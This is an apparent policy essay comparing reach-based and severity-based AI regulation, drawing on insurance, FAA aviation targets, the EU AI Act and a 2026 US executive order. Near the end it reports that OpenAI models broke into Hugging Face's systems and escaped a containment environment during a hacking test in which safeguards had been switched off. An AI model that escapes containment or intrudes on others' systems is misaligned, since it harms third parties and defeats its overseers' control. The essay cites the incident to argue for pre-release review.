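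These approvals allow insurers to exclude AI but do not show how many policies now exclude it. CSIS also cites a table of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight kinds of business insurance, which marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. That figure exaggerates the gap, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. For example, insurance for employment disputes still covers discrimination by an AI hiring tool, so a company does not need its fire insurance to cover it too.

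Insurers have at least two reasons to be cautious. First, AI errors can repeat across transactions and losses may become more correlated, as the insurer Chubb tells customers in its *AI Risk Manager Guide*. Second, insurers usually can't see which models a customer uses or how well anyone has tested them. If they charge everyone the same premium, the customers with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy.

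Some insurers sell AI cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. This gives the insurer a reason to test the model itself and charge less if it does well, so the company that sells or uses the model bears part of the cost of weak testing. But the insured amounts are small. CSIS puts the limit for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, whereas Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

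It is also uncertain whether insurers would demand good testing. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers had mostly competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers improve their security. CSIS takes this as a reason to give AI insurers better information, through licensed organisations that check AI systems and a national database of incidents.

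Governments have sometimes agreed to cover part of losses too large for private insurers, as the United States did for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. CSIS suggests preparing a similar arrangement for AI, but notes that the US has only about a hundred power reactors, all in known places, while a fault in one AI model could appear in thousands of businesses. A government guarantee would also shift some of the losses from sellers to taxpayers, so sellers would have less reason to test unless the guarantee required evidence of testing.

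### The aviation target

Regulators can also require testing directly, and aviation authorities base their requirements mainly on how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the limits for large aircraft in its current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Slight loss of safety margin, or discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
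| Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The last number, usually written 10⁻⁹, goes back to the Concorde supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them, or one in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of system failure that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

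10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different history, in which aircraft systems caused four accidents per 10 million hours and regulators aimed for fewer than one. In both accounts, the target depends on a round-number guess about the number of dangerous failures. The FAA says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

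A limit per flight hour does not get stricter as more aircraft fly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 7 percent chance of happening at least once. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance would be about 53 percent.

However, the FAA also defines the strictest category in words, as a failure that nobody expects to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The larger fleet would meet the numerical limit but would not, in any ordinary sense, fit this definition. The FAA does not accept the number alone if experience shows that the failure can happen. Its rule therefore depends on reach as well as severity, at least in principle.

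Under the guidance, no single failure should be catastrophic, and several failures count as one if nobody can show that they are independent. By this definition, 50 copies of the same AI model could not serve as backups for one another, because they would share the same faults. If engineers cannot test a complex system exhaustively, the guidance allows them to check its requirements, design and construction in a planned way instead, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm.

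US law applies a similar principle to medical devices, dividing them into three classes by risk. Companies generally need approval before selling a device in the highest class.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The term is limited to risks from the most capable models. It covers large effects on the European market due to the models' reach, and actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely.

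Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training used more than a set amount of computation. The European Commission can also add a model after considering criteria that include its size, training data, abilities and number of registered users. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is only one criterion, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

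Business users are easy to count but may be a poor measure of exposure. A general-purpose model that suggests captions to 10,000 small shops would reach the threshold, but a model that decided every unemployment claim in a country might have only one business user, and the claimants might not be registered users.

The Act separately regulates "high-risk" systems according to what people use them for. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the duties for these systems and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies. According to CSIS, the duties will apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lighter paperwork for small companies is reasonable if their products affect few people, but a small company can sell a model that makes millions of decisions.

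### Thirty days in the United States

The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", who would also have early access. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking abilities, rather than on how many users they have.

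The order says nothing in this part creates a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. It reports that the administration apparently finished the details in early August but did not publish them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the government does with its 30 days.

A fixed period can still make sense because reviewers can assign more people to a widely used model instead of taking longer, as the agency can in its own testing. But a review of hacking ability would not show whether a model wrongly refuses benefits, however many people carried it out.

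### Small dangerous systems and large safe ones

Critics of rules based on reach can object that such rules let small but dangerous systems escape review and burden popular ones that do little harm. Some invented systems show when this is right:

| System | Decisions a year | Harm from one failure | Harm a year if 1 in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | 1,000,000,000 | $0.01 | $10,000 |
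| Benefits model | 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Drug-dosing model in one hospital | 10,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| The same dosing model in 1,000 hospitals | 10,000,000 | $5 million | $50 billion |

Multiplying the number of decisions by the harm from one failure puts all four cases in a sensible order. Ranking them by reach alone would give the spelling checker the most scrutiny and the single hospital's dosing model the least, which is clearly wrong. A rule based only on severity would treat the dosing model the same way in one hospital as in 1,000, although the possible harm is 1,000 times greater across 1,000 hospitals.

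Reach also determines who can afford a review. A $1 million review adds 10 cents to the cost of each decision if 1,000 hospitals use the dosing model, and $100 if only one hospital uses it. For a rare disease that needs only 100 dosing decisions a year, the review would add $10,000 to each and cost more than the $500,000 of harm expected from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A doctor could check all 100 decisions instead, which is often a good way to supervise a small dangerous system but is impractical for one that makes 10 million decisions.

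The objection is strongest when one failure can harm people who have nothing to do with the system. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. CSIS notes that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test and the models escaped from an environment meant to contain them. A rule based on the number of users could have missed these models. Models with such abilities need review before anyone uses them, as the US order recognises.

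Popular but harmless systems are easier to regulate. A regulator can use reach to decide which systems to review first, then assess how much harm the worst single failure could do. For the spelling checker, that assessment might take a day. If its maker later let it rewrite prescriptions, the regulator would need to reassess it, even if the number of users had not changed.

The regulator should also add up the decisions made by every product that uses the same underlying model. Otherwise a seller could stay below the threshold by offering one model under 20 names, and a fault in the model would still affect all 20 products.
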